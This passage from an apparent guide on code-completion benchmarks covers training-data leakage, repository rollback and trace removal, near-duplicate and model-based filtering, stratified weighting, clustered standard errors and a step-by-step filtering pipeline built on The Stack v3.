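Ma and colleagues could not get HumanEvo's software environment to run, so they made artificial earlier versions of the repositories in REPOCOD, an existing benchmark with 980 functions from 11 Python projects. An AI agent receives a list of the places that seem to refer to the target function. It deletes the function, its callers and other traces, such as the printed messages in the `save` example, while trying to keep the rest of the project working. A second agent scores the result from 0 to 5, and the first agent tries again if the score is below 4.

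They needed these states to test SpecAgent, a system that analyzes a repository in advance and prepares notes for a completion model. The notes contain useful passages and predictions of functions the developer might write next. In the table, the first column lists the model that prepared the notes and the second lists the model that wrote the code.

| Notes by | Code by | Pass@1, traces removed | Pass@1, original repository |
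|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.7% | 27.1% |

The original repository raised the score in every case, by 2.5 to 6.3 points. With notes by Claude, the larger Qwen model scored clearly higher than the smaller one in the original repository, but the two were practically equal without the traces. With notes by Qwen3-Coder, the gap changed in the opposite direction, so the repository's effect on the gap may be due to chance.

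These differences may overstate the leak, because in the runs on the original repository, SpecAgent prepared its notes after the developer had started the function. It could therefore also have used the function's name and description, which a real tool would have at that point.

BM25, a simpler retrieval method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, gained little even with the leak. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.2% without other files to 17.6% on the original repository. The effect of a leak therefore depends on how well the system can exploit it, and a benchmark that seems safe with simple retrieval may not be safe with an agent.

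### Which remedy to use

| | Rolling back | Removing traces |
|---|---|---|
| Repository state | one that really existed | a plausible reconstruction |
| Callers and tests of the target | gone, if they came later | gone, if the agent finds them |
| Later code unrelated to the target | gone | still there |
| Useful code since deleted | restored | still missing |
| What the builder needs | the project's history | a capable agent and a way to check its work |

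The third row shows the most important difference. The removal agent looks for references to the target, so it would have left the 2022 Django function in place. It can also fail without anyone noticing. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scoring agent may have missed the same traces as the removal agent.

Rolling back is the better choice whenever the history is available. HumanEvo was laborious to build because its tests require a working installation of each old version. A completion benchmark scored by text matching needs only the old files, which git can restore in seconds. Removing traces makes sense when a dataset contains a single snapshot of each project, or when the old versions no longer run and the benchmark depends on tests.

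Git history records when a developer committed a group of changes, but not the order in which they typed them. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of completion in the programming language Pharo, builds 2,185 tasks from commits by hiding 3 to 10 tokens of newly added code. When the prompt includes other methods changed in the same commit, they appear in random order because their original order is unknown. Some may have been written after the hidden code. Using only the previous commit avoids this, but it can remove a helper function the developer wrote minutes earlier.

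Moved code can also leak the answer. If a commit moves a function to a new file, git can show its lines as newly added, even though the previous commit contains the same function in its old place. The retrieval program can then find the complete answer in the rolled-back repository. The builder should search that repository for the hidden passage and drop the task if the commit merely moved it.

### CrossCodeEval

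CrossCodeEval (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known benchmark that tries to keep answers out of the prompt by filtering. It tests whether models can use code from other files, and has 9,928 tasks from 1,002 repositories in four languages.

| Language | Repositories | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 471 | 2,665 |
| Java | 239 | 2,139 |
| TypeScript | 193 | 3,356 |
| C# | 99 | 1,768 |

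On 1 September 2023, Ding and colleagues collected permissively licensed repositories created between March and June of that year. They left out forks and kept small projects with at least three stars and between 10 and 50 source files. They then removed every repository containing any file that exactly matched one in The Stack. This is stricter than removing only the matching files, but it misses near-copies.

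CrossCodeEval finds lines that depend on other files by replacing each import from the same project with an empty class and running a program that reports errors in code. For example, one test file calls `camel_to_snake`, a function of the imported class `CaseConverter`. Once the class is empty, the program reports that the function does not exist, so its definition must be in another file. The hidden answer runs from a random point before such a name to the end of the statement. As in RepoBench's hardest setting, only the first use of a name in a file can become a task.

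Ding and colleagues then removed tasks with very short prompts, answers shorter than 3 or longer than 30 tokens, duplicate answers, or answers that appeared word for word in another file of the repository. Together these filters eliminated 15–20% of the tasks. Finally, they had StarCoderBase-1B, a small open model, complete each task from the current file alone and removed the tasks it got exactly right, which were fewer than 10%.

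The result does reflect the use of other files. In a check of 100 Python and 50 Java tasks, people judged that almost every answer contained a name defined outside the current file, and that they could predict only about 2% of answers from the current file alone. The largest StarCoder model exactly matched 8.8% of Python answers without other files and 15.7% with passages retrieved from them.

Ding and colleagues also tried including the answer in the retrieval query, which raised the same model's score to 21.0%. They did this only to estimate what better retrieval could achieve, but the result shows that an answer can leak through the query even if the builder never puts it directly in the prompt.

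CrossCodeEval does not roll its repositories back, and Ma and colleagues list it among the benchmarks with future context leakage. Its projects were at most six months old at collection, which limits how much later code they can contain, but they still include callers and tests of recent functions.

### Near-copies inside a project

The search for word-for-word answers misses a call with one renamed argument, although a model could copy the rest. Some exact copies may also have passed the filter. In a banking program shown in the CrossCodeEval paper, the hidden answer is `SCF.Transaction(mydb, acc_no, amount)`. The retrieved file contains the same statement, inside a function with the same name and nearly the same menu. Perhaps the example predates the filter, or the authors adapted it for the illustration. The two files are evidently versions of one program, so a model given one can complete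 much of the other by copying.

In *REPOSHAPLEY*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model to decide which retrieved passages to keep. When preparing the training repositories, they compared up to 200 files per project using SimHash and discarded a project if more than 30% of its files were near-duplicates. They explain that the top search results would otherwise be mostly copies of the same file. They also skipped folders with names such as `vendor` and `build`, which often contain second copies of a project's files.

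A benchmark builder can use the same rule as a quick first filter on test repositories, but it is too lenient to prevent leakage on its own. If a project just passes and the builder picks test files at random, about 30% of them will have a near-copy elsewhere in the project. The rule also discards the usable files of a project that fails. After applying it, the builder should compare each test file with the rest of its own repository.

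### Filtering tasks with a model

Deleting the tasks that StarCoderBase-1B solved makes CrossCodeEval harder, but it may also treat some models unfairly. Models from one family train on similar data and tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the filter removes more of their successes than of other models'. The paper's Python results hint at such an effect:

| Model | Exact match, current file only | Edit similarity, current file only | Exact match, with retrieved passages |
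|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 0.2% | 54.8 | 8.2% |
| CodeGen-350M | 2.7% | 52.9 | 7.0% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 4.8% | 57.5 | 11.7% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 4.9% | 55.8 | 9.6% |

StarCoderBase-1B scores almost zero in the first column because the filter deleted its correct answers. It beats CodeGen-350M in the other two columns. StarCoderBase-3B is also slightly behind a CodeGen model of similar size in the first column and ahead in the others. The filter may have lowered its first-column score by a few points, but StarCoder models may instead be better at using retrieved passages. Scores on the deleted tasks would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

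The bias can be large even if the filter removes few tasks. For example, if it removed 9% of tasks, and StarCoderBase-3B would have solved 70% of those and CodeGen-2.7B 40%, the two models would have scored 10.6% and 8.1% without the filter. The filter would have turned a clear lead for StarCoderBase-3B into a near tie.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this bias by filtering four language-understanding tests with each of 18 models. Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly all models, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Models built on the same base as the filter did much worse than they otherwise would have. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then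 so close that a few answers could change the ranking.

These effects are probably much weaker in CrossCodeEval. Phang and colleagues used a more aggressive method that usually removed over half of a test in its first round, while Ding and colleagues filtered only once, with a weak model. But Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered tests contained an unusually large share of questions on which people disagreed about the answer, and this may well apply to code. The equivalent in code completion is a gap that nobody could fill exactly, such as the wording of a message to the user. The people who checked CrossCodeEval wanted to remove 2.5% of the Python tasks and 7% of the Java tasks, many of them because the answer contained a long string. Deleting predictable tasks raises the share of such gaps, which favours models that have memorised the file.

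The filter also makes the test less like everyday work, which includes many easy lines. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that two models can be nearly tied on easy questions and far apart on hard ones, so the comparison depends on the mix. A test of hard cross-file completions is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores do not estimate how often a tool will be right in daily use.

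A builder who wants to remove easy tasks could delete only those that several unrelated models solve. Better still, the builder could keep these tasks, label them and report scores with and without them. The builder can then check whether using those models for selection biased the scores. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used five model families to select its questions. To check for bias, it compared 15 models from those families with three from others on all 2,345 questions.

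### When copying is the right answer

Removing every task whose answer appears elsewhere in the repository removes some of the tasks on which a completion tool is most useful. Programmers repeat themselves, and a good completion tool should take advantage of it. If a project has nine functions that load a table in the same way, a developer writing the tenth will want the same pattern. Ding and colleagues credit repetition for part of the benefit of retrieval. In one of their examples, a similar function in another file shows the model how to complete a call. About half of the passages retrieved for Python tasks came from the same folder as the test file.

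This objection is right about code that already existed. The developer could have opened the older file and copied from it, so a tool that does the same is working as intended. But the objection does not justify including code that was written later. A tool that seems good at completing a function by using its callers and tests will not have them when a developer needs help writing a new one.

The builder should therefore decide what to keep by when the code appeared, and not by how closely it resembles the answer:

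| What the retrieval program finds | Could the developer have used it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| an older function with the same pattern | yes | keep it |
| a later function with the same pattern | no | roll back |
| a caller of the hidden function | usually not | roll back |
| a test of the hidden function | only if the developer wrote the test first | keep it if an earlier commit contains it |
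| the hidden function in its old place | yes, but nobody typed it again | drop the task |

With this rule, the builder can label tasks that have word-for-word answers in the project instead of deleting them. After rolling back the project, the builder searches it and marks each task whose answer, or something close to it, was already there. Scores on the marked tasks show how well a tool finds and reuses existing code, while scores on the rest show how well it does when there is nothing to copy.

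## Choosing the mix of projects and comparing models fairly

The fourth condition for a held-out test is that the test projects represent the use the score should predict. A benchmark's overall score is an average over the projects its builder chose. Choosing different projects can change a model's score by many points, and sometimes changes which of two models scores higher.

### Strata and weights

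A stratum is a group of test projects that share an attribute, such as language, size or popularity. In stratified sampling, the builder divides the available projects into strata and draws a set number of tasks from each. The weighted score is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where sᵢ is the model's average score in stratum i and wᵢ is that stratum's share of the intended use. The weights add up to 1. They don't have to match the make-up of the test set, so a builder can test 300 tasks in a rare language and still give that language a weight of 2%.

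Suppose model A completes 60% of tasks from small projects and 30% from large ones, while model B completes 58% and 34%. Their overall scores depend on the mix:

| Weight of small projects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| 67% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 38.8% |

With the same two models and no leakage, model A leads when small projects have more than two thirds of the weight, and model B leads when they have less.

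*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) measures how fragile such a lead is by finding the smallest change in weights that erases it. With the 80% mix, moving 13 percentage points of weight from small to large projects is enough to erase the lead. If A led on both small and large projects, no weights could put B ahead.

### Choosing the weights

The builder should base the weights on a description of the intended use, written before seeing any scores, because someone who picks weights afterwards can often choose which model wins. A company could count how many completions its programmers request for each language and project size. Requests are a better unit than repositories because one busy repository can generate more requests than fifty idle ones. A builder without usage data can weight the strata equally, but should say that this choice is arbitrary.

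Other readers will have other uses in mind, so the builder should also publish the score, the number of tasks and the number of repositories for each stratum. A reader who sees only the overall scores, 54.0% for A and 53.2% for B, cannot tell that B is better on large projects.

Testing the same number of tasks in each stratum makes the weighted score only slightly less precise. Suppose a builder has 1,000 independent tasks and wants small projects to count for 80% of the score. With 800 small-project tasks and 200 large-project ones, A's weighted score has a standard error of 1.5 points. With 500 of each, that rises to 1.8 points, but the standard error for large projects alone falls from 3.2 points to 2.0.

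Chopra used this approach to study project histories. He drew 40 repositories at random from each of eight languages, then weighted each language by its share of the 122,189 repositories he had sampled from. He also reports results with the languages weighted equally.

A builder can't stratify by everything at once. Six languages, four sizes, five prompt lengths and three popularity levels make 360 combinations, so 1,000 tasks would leave fewer than three in each on average. It is better to stratify by the two or three attributes most likely to affect the comparison and record the rest as labels.

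### What project attributes stand for

Most attributes are easy to record but only stand in for something the builder cares about.

| Attribute | What it stands in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language | the language the user writes | does not show what kind of program it is |
| Repository size | how much relevant code is outside the current file | a large project may consist of independent parts |
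| Context length | how much code the model can draw on | depends on the retrieval program as well as the project |
| Stars | popularity and, loosely, quality | also reflects size and likely exposure in training |
| Age | whether a model could have trained on the code | new projects can contain old files |
| Domain | the libraries and patterns in use | one project often covers several domains |
| Licence | whether developers were free to train on the code | has little to do with difficulty |
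| Owner type | coding conventions and internal frameworks | public data contains almost no private company code |

Language is the most reliable of these, since a file's language is easy to identify and users know which one they write.

Stars are much harder to interpret. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) treats them as the best available sign of popularity and therefore of quality, but popular projects also tend to be large. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) grouped Java projects by stars, watchers and forks, and found an average of 18,000 lines of code in the least popular group, 46,000 in the middle group and 113,000 in the most popular. Requiring a minimum number of stars therefore also favors larger projects, and probably code that models have trained on.

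The choice of minimum star count matters because stars are unevenly distributed. Among the 200 benchmark projects in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the median is 786 stars and the mean is 4,536. CrossCodeEval required three stars, while REPOCOD, a benchmark of whole Python functions, required 2,000. More than half of those 200 projects would fall below REPOCOD's minimum, as would 49% of the projects in *ProgramBench* (2026).

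Size labels are not comparable between benchmarks. In *RealBench* (2026), the largest of four levels starts at 2,000 lines. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* counts anything under 500 KB (about 12,500 lines at 40 characters per line) as small. A 5,000-line project would therefore be in the top level of the first and the bottom level of the second. Measures that combine several attributes can also be wrong without anyone noticing. ProgramBench rates difficulty by lines of code and number of dependencies, but 22 of its projects had no dependency list in a standard format, so they count as having no dependencies.

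Owner type is the hardest part of the project mix to cover. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* tests five well-known Python libraries and acknowledges a bias towards mature public projects with clean histories. Results may differ on private monorepos and fast-changing products, and reweighting public libraries cannot make up for their absence.

### How existing benchmarks divide their projects

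In *Long Code Arena*, Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) built one of the few completion benchmarks that explicitly group tasks by project size. They started from 4,343 repositories with permissive licences, at least 10,000 lines of code, 1,000 commits and ten contributors. For the completion tasks, they looked for newly added Python files and restored each project to the commit before the file appeared. They then sorted the files into four sets by how much Python code the project contained at that point, with at most five files per repository in each set.

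| Set | Python code in the project | Files | Lines to complete | Lines using code from older project files | Exact match, current file only | Exact match, with other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 48,000 characters | 144 | 4,686 | 2% | 35% | 37% |
| Medium | up to 192,000 | 224 | 8,676 | 26% | 39% | 49% |
| Large | up to 768,000 | 270 | 9,631 | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Huge | over 768,000 | 296 | 9,810 | 30% | 39% | 45% |

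The scores are for CodeLlama-7B. Other files helped most in the medium and large sets. The small set had little other code to use, and in the huge set, much of the project would not have fitted into the 16,000-token prompt.

The small set probably doesn't represent small projects. Every repository had to reach 10,000 lines, but 48,000 characters of Python is only about 1,200 lines, so most of these files must come from the early days of projects that later grew, or from projects written largely in other languages. In the small set, 30% of lines use something defined in another file of the same commit, compared with 10% in the huge set. That would fit young projects, whose developers add many files at once. The set is therefore better for testing code completion when someone is starting a project than when they are maintaining a small one.

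The levels in RepoBench v1.1 are based on the length of the prompt, while the sets in Long Code Arena are based on the size of the project. A large project can produce a short prompt if the retrieval program selects only a few passages. An average over prompt lengths, such as the one DeepSeek reported, also gives each length a weight, and these weights may not match the mix of prompts that a real tool sends.

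For *RepoMasterEval* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), developers at ByteDance sorted 115 Python and 173 TypeScript tasks by what the code does, using categories such as machine learning and server-side code. This is more precise than giving a whole project one domain, but the tasks come from only three repositories per language. All six repositories were started after March 2023 and had at least 100 stars. The Python ones include gpt-engineer, and 27% of the Python tasks involve machine learning or natural language processing. As with the search for new pytest projects described earlier, a date filter seems to have favoured AI software.

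The benchmark also shows how the effect of one attribute can be confused with that of another. DeepSeek-Coder-33B completed 44.9% of the Python tasks and 34.6% of the TypeScript tasks. Part of this gap may come from task length rather than language, because 43% of the TypeScript tasks required a whole function, compared with 13% of the Python tasks.

The Heap has a similar problem because it takes the most-starred projects first, up to 50,000 per language. That includes nearly every project in a rare language but only the more popular ones in Python. Comparing a model's scores across languages therefore also means comparing popular code with obscure code.

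### How often the mix changes the ranking

RepoMasterEval contains real examples of the reversal. GPT-3.5 beat StarCoder2-15B in Python, 35.3% to 29.4%, but lost in TypeScript, 19.4% to 22.4%. GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead with the benchmark's own mix, but would fall behind if Python made up less than about a third of the tasks.

Within Python, GPT-3.5 and Codestral are almost tied overall, and each leads in three of the six categories:

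| Category | Tasks | GPT-3.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tools | 40 | 35.5% | 32.0% |
| Programming basics | 25 | 46.4% | 44.0% |
| Machine learning | 19 | 30.5% | 27.4% |
| Natural language processing | 13 | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Data structures and algorithms | 11 | 20.0% | 30.9% |
| Data management and analysis | 7 | 31.4% | 48.6% |
| All tasks | 115 | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| Categories weighted equally | | 33.2% | 37.1% |

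Equal weights turn the tie into a lead of almost four points for Codestral. However, much of that lead comes from data management, where each model attempted only seven tasks, five times each, and Codestral succeeded six more times. Giving a tiny stratum a large weight also magnifies its random error.

The amount of context can also change how models rank. *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion* (Sapronov and Glukhov, 2025) tested small models on lines from Long Code Arena's large set that use code from elsewhere in the project. Given only the current file, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B matched 25.1% of the lines and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B matched 22.6%. With a longer prompt that included other files, Qwen matched 44.2% and DeepSeek 42.3%. This smaller gap could be due to chance, and DeepSeek stayed ahead on lines that used code from the same file. Still, the result is a good reason to test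 models with the amount of context the real tool will supply.

Models often keep the same ranking when the mix of projects changes. REPOCOD, introduced in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), takes 314 of its 980 tasks from one project, scikit-learn. GPT-4o solved 13.7% of these and 58.1% of the tasks from the web framework Flask. If each of the 11 projects counted equally, GPT-4o's score would rise from 27.0% to 32.2%, but the ranking of all ten models would stay the same. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tried weighting the 57 repositories in its own benchmark equally. Scores rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and the ranking did not change.

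When models score close together, random error is usually a bigger obstacle to comparing them than the choice of repository weights. Huang examined all 45 pairs among the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, giving each repository equal weight and requiring a lead of at least two points. Only five pairs had a clear and stable result, one depended on the weights, and the other 39 were too close or too uncertain to call.

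### Many tasks from few repositories

Tasks from the same repository share libraries, conventions and often a level of difficulty, so a model that succeeds on one is more likely to succeed on another. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if tasks from the same repository are no more alike than tasks from different ones, and 1 if a model gets the same result on every task within each repository.

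With m tasks from each repository, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of tasks by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision. With 1,000 tasks from 20 repositories, m is 50. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is about 169. A score of 40% then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, compared with about 3 if the grouping by repository is ignored.

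| Design | Tasks | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 repositories, 50 tasks each | 1,000 | 169 | 375 |
| 20 repositories, 100 tasks each | 2,000 | 183 | 458 |
| 40 repositories, 25 tasks each | 1,000 | 294 | 551 |
| 1,000 repositories, 1 task each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of tasks per repository adds very little to the benchmark's effective size. With R repositories, that size cannot exceed R/ρ, however many tasks each one supplies. For 20 repositories and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the limit is 200. Adding repositories therefore increases the effective size much more than adding gaps in the same files.

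The value of ρ depends on the benchmark. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a median of 0.034 across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.012 after adjusting for difficulty. Projects differ more in REPOCOD, where GPT-4o's published scores by repository imply a correlation of about 0.10. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports 0.08 to 0.16, but for measures of how coding agents behave during a session. A builder should estimate ρ from a first run instead of assuming a value.

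RepoEval draws on 16 projects, so at a within-project correlation of 0.1 it provides no more information than 160 independent tasks would, however many tasks it includes. Its projects are also small, averaging 119 files and 7,400 lines. REPOCOD's are much larger, averaging 2,610 files and 290,000 lines.

A further problem with REPOCOD is its uneven spread of tasks across repositories. When repositories contribute different numbers of tasks, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared task counts divided by the total number of tasks. For REPOCOD, m is about 151, so at a correlation of 0.1 its 980 tasks are equivalent to about 61 independent ones. The large share from scikit-learn may come from REPOCOD's rule that each function must have more than ten lines of documentation, which favours thoroughly documented projects.

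A single project can decide which model ranks higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 171 of REPOCOD's tasks and DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 168. But on the 86 tasks from the library more-itertools, Claude solved 33 and DeepSeekCoder solved 10. Without that library, DeepSeekCoder would lead, with 17.7% of the remaining tasks solved to Claude's 15.4%.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models task by task removes some of the random error. If a task is hard for both, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the per-task differences in score.

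Suppose model A solves 42% of 1,000 tasks and model B solves 40%. Treating the scores as coming from separate tests gives the difference a standard error of 2.2 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. If the models' results differ on only 100 tasks, with A solving 60 of them and B the other 40, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the same lead is just large enough to be statistically significant.

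That calculation still assumes independent tasks. Miller's version for grouped tasks is equivalent to

standard error = (1/n) √( Σ Dᵣ² ),

where n is the number of tasks and Dᵣ is the sum, over all tasks in repository r, of each difference minus the average difference. If A's advantage is spread evenly over the repositories, the positive and negative deviations within each one largely cancel. If a few repositories account for the advantage, their sums are large and so is the standard error. In the example, with 50 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.03 between the differences, it rises from 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the lead is no longer significant. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports paired and grouped comparisons of this kind.

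Running each task several times and averaging the results also makes comparisons more precise. For HumanEval's 164 tasks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error for a paired comparison of about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it. Averaging reduces only the variation in a model's answers to the same task, so it doesn't make up for a small number of repositories.

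Another way to allow for grouping is to resample by repository. A program draws repositories at random with replacement until it has as many as the benchmark contains, keeps all the tasks from each, and recalculates the difference between the models. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) uses this method to check its results on two test sets, with 12 and 153 repositories.

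The method becomes unreliable when there are few repositories. Qiu took samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested how often such an interval contained a system's score on the full benchmark. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time.

| Repositories in the sample | Tasks from each | How often the interval contained the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 53% |
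| 1 | 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. RepoMasterEval's three repositories per language are far too few for this method. Qiu instead estimates the correlation ρ from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to 94–95%. The experiment used single scores, so a builder who compares two models should estimate ρ from the paired differences.

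Counting how many repositories favour each model is also useful. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two ways of running one model on SWE-bench Verified. One had a solve rate 17.2 percentage points higher, with an interval from 9.6 to 20.1 points. It did better in six repositories, worse in none, and tied in the other five. A test based only on these counts fell just short of significance, because six repositories cannot provide much evidence however large the differences are.

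### How leakage filters change the mix

A strict leakage filter skews the test set toward less popular projects and more unusual code. Files from popular projects are more likely to have a copy in the training data, because these projects have more forks and other programmers vendor their code more often. Conventional code is also more likely to match by coincidence, as with the HumanEval problems matched in The Pile.

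Suppose half of 1,000 candidate tasks come from popular projects and half from obscure ones. The filter rejects 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, which leaves 300 and 450 tasks. Popular projects then make up 40% of the test instead of 50%. A model that completes 60% of tasks from popular projects and 30% from obscure ones scores 42% on the remaining tasks, but would score 45% on the original mix.

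Weighting each group by its original share brings the score back to 45% if the rejected tasks were as difficult as the others in their group. They probably were not, since the filter is most likely to reject the most conventional tasks. Narrower groups reduce this problem. If the filter removes an entire group, as it might with famous Python libraries, weighting cannot restore it, and the builder has to say that the score does not cover such projects.

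How much these filters change scores is an open question. Benchmark builders can investigate it by publishing how many tasks they reject in each stratum and by testing a model that was trained on neither the rejected nor the accepted tasks. If that model does better on the rejected tasks, the filter has made the benchmark harder as well as cleaner.

### Tasks that are clean for every model

Models train on different data, so a task may be clean for one and leaked for another. A builder can score each model on all the tasks that are clean for that model, or score every model on the tasks that are clean for all of them.

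The first method uses more tasks but can rank the models in the wrong order. In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 conventional tasks and 500 unusual ones. On unseen code, model A completes 62% of the conventional tasks and 32% of the unusual ones. Model B completes 60% and 30%, so A is better at both. But A's training data contains 300 of the conventional tasks, while B's contains only 50 of those 300.

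| Tasks used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| each model's own clean tasks | 40.6% (700 tasks) | 44.2% (950 tasks) |
| tasks clean for both | 40.6% (700 tasks) | 38.6% (700 tasks) |
| own clean tasks, both types weighted equally | 47.0% | 45.0% |

When each model is scored on its own clean tasks, B appears to lead by almost four points because its test contains more of the easy tasks. Riddell and colleagues' comparison of StarCoderBase with Pythia had the same weakness.

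The common set should be the default for rankings, as it also allows task-by-task comparison. Huang applies a similar rule to leaderboards, comparing systems only on the kinds of task for which they all have results. But the common set shrinks as models are added. If each of five models had independently trained on 20% of the tasks, only 33% would be clean for all five. The real loss is often smaller because training sets overlap, but the remaining tasks become steadily more obscure. The builder should store every model's result on every task, so that earlier scores can be recalculated when a model is added, without rerunning the earlier models. To compare only two models, it is enough to use the tasks that are clean for both.

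Weighting each model's own clean tasks, as in the last row, is a reasonable alternative when the common set is too small. It corrects only for differences between strata, so it fails if one model's clean tasks are harder than the other's within the same stratum.

### Exposure as a stratum

Instead of deleting leaked tasks, a builder can label them and treat exposure as another stratum. For two models, this gives four groups:

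| Whose training data contains the task | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| neither model's | which model is better on unseen code |
| only A's | A's ability plus any benefit from exposure |
| only B's | B's ability plus any benefit from exposure |
| both models' | which model is better on code both have trained on |

Only results from the first group support a claim about held-out performance. Comparing A's lead there with its lead in the second or third group estimates how much exposure matters, as with StarCoderBase and CodeGen on MBPP. The builder should make this comparison within strata of size and domain, since exposed tasks are often more conventional. The labels should also distinguish exact copies from near-copies.

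The last group helps predict performance on public projects in both models' training data. A company with private code should give it no weight, while the maintainers of a popular library might give it most of the weight. Combining the groups without stating their weights would tend to favour larger models, which gain more from duplicated code.

This approach works for models with open training data, and The Heap's labels provide much of what it requires. For a closed model, the builder can only sort tasks by whether their code became public before or after the model's release. The later group was not in the training data, except for any copies of older code, but an unknown share of the earlier group was.

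## Building one benchmark step by step

Suppose a team wants to compare how well models complete Python, Java and TypeScript code. It starts with 20,000 permissively licensed GitHub repositories created between 8 August 2025 and 30 June 2026, and wants a test set of 1,800 tasks. The counts for this project are invented, except where the text credits a source.

The starting date comes after The Stack v3's crawl ended on 7 August 2025. Some of the models got all their code from this dataset, so the team can check its candidates directly against their training data. Before looking at any code, the team sets the stratum weights and writes down its intended claim that the tasks are held out for models whose code came only from The Stack v3.

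### The Stack v3 as an overlap index

Hugging Face's page for the full corpus lists the fields that make it usable as an index:

| Field | What it records | What the team uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| `repo_id` | GitHub's numeric ID | looking up a candidate or the project it was forked from |
| `forked_from` | the original project's name, if the repository is a fork | tracing a match in a fork back to the original |
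| `commit_id` | the latest commit at the time of the crawl | finding candidates that continue an indexed project |
| `content_id` | a SHA-1 hash of the file's text | finding exact copies |
| `repo_ids` | all repositories that contain that text | seeing whether a candidate's matches come from one project or many |
| `is_vendor`, `is_generated` | a detection tool's guess about the file's origin | classifying candidate files with the same tool |
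| `dedup_cluster` | a number shared by a group of near-duplicates | finding the relatives of a matching file |

Git also identifies files by SHA-1, but it adds a short header before hashing, so its IDs don't match `content_id`. The team has to convert each file to UTF-8 and hash the text alone. The cluster numbers cover only indexed files, so the team also has to compute MinHash signatures for its own files and search for near-copies.

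The search should cover the full corpus, even for models trained on the smaller training subset. The subset keeps only one file per cluster, preferring the repository with the most stars. A candidate may match only the discarded files, even though the retained file contains the same passage. Other developers may also build training sets from the full corpus and keep different files. According to Hugging Face's page for the subset, it covers 173 million repositories, 51 million fewer than the full corpus, and replaces personal data such as emails and passwords with placeholders, which changes the text.

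Even the full corpus leaves out a lot of code that a model may have trained on. It excludes files with non-permissive licences, so a GPL parser copied into a candidate could go unnoticed. The team can fill part of this gap by also searching The Heap, which consists of copyleft repositories.

The corpus also has only one snapshot of each repository's main branch, without its history. Chopra found that the median source file has had seven versions in a typical repository and 26 in mature projects. A programmer may have copied any of these versions. Some old versions survive in forks and clones. Wu and colleagues found that 3% to 12% of the fixes in six bug-fixing benchmarks were in The Stack v2 but no longer in the latest snapshot of their own repositories. They attribute this to such copies. The Stack v3 may contain fewer such copies because its crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars.

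The corpus lists 43.9 billion files but stores no text for 28.3 billion of them. About 14.8 billion of these still have a `content_id`, so the team can find exact copies of them but not near-copies.

The index does not cover closed training sets, but Wu and colleagues offer an indirect test called BenchChecker. It gives a model code from a repository, stopping just before a rare word that the context does not suggest, and counts how often the model supplies the word. It then checks whether the benchmark's fix was in the repository at the model's training cut-off. On three open models, BenchChecker ranked a leaked item above a clean one about 90% of the time, while methods based on the model's probabilities did little better than chance. The team can use the rare-word test to look for signs that a closed model has trained on the team's test repositories.

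### The order of the filters

| Step | Repositories left | Files left | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 20,000 | | |
| 1. Drop forks, tutorials and collections | 15,200 | | |
| 2. Download the rest and drop continuations of indexed projects | 14,300 | 1,430,000 | |
| 3. Set aside vendored, generated and very short files | 14,100 | 960,000 | |
| 4. Remove exact copies | 11,800 | 750,000 | |
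| 5. Remove near-copies | 10,900 | 675,000 | |
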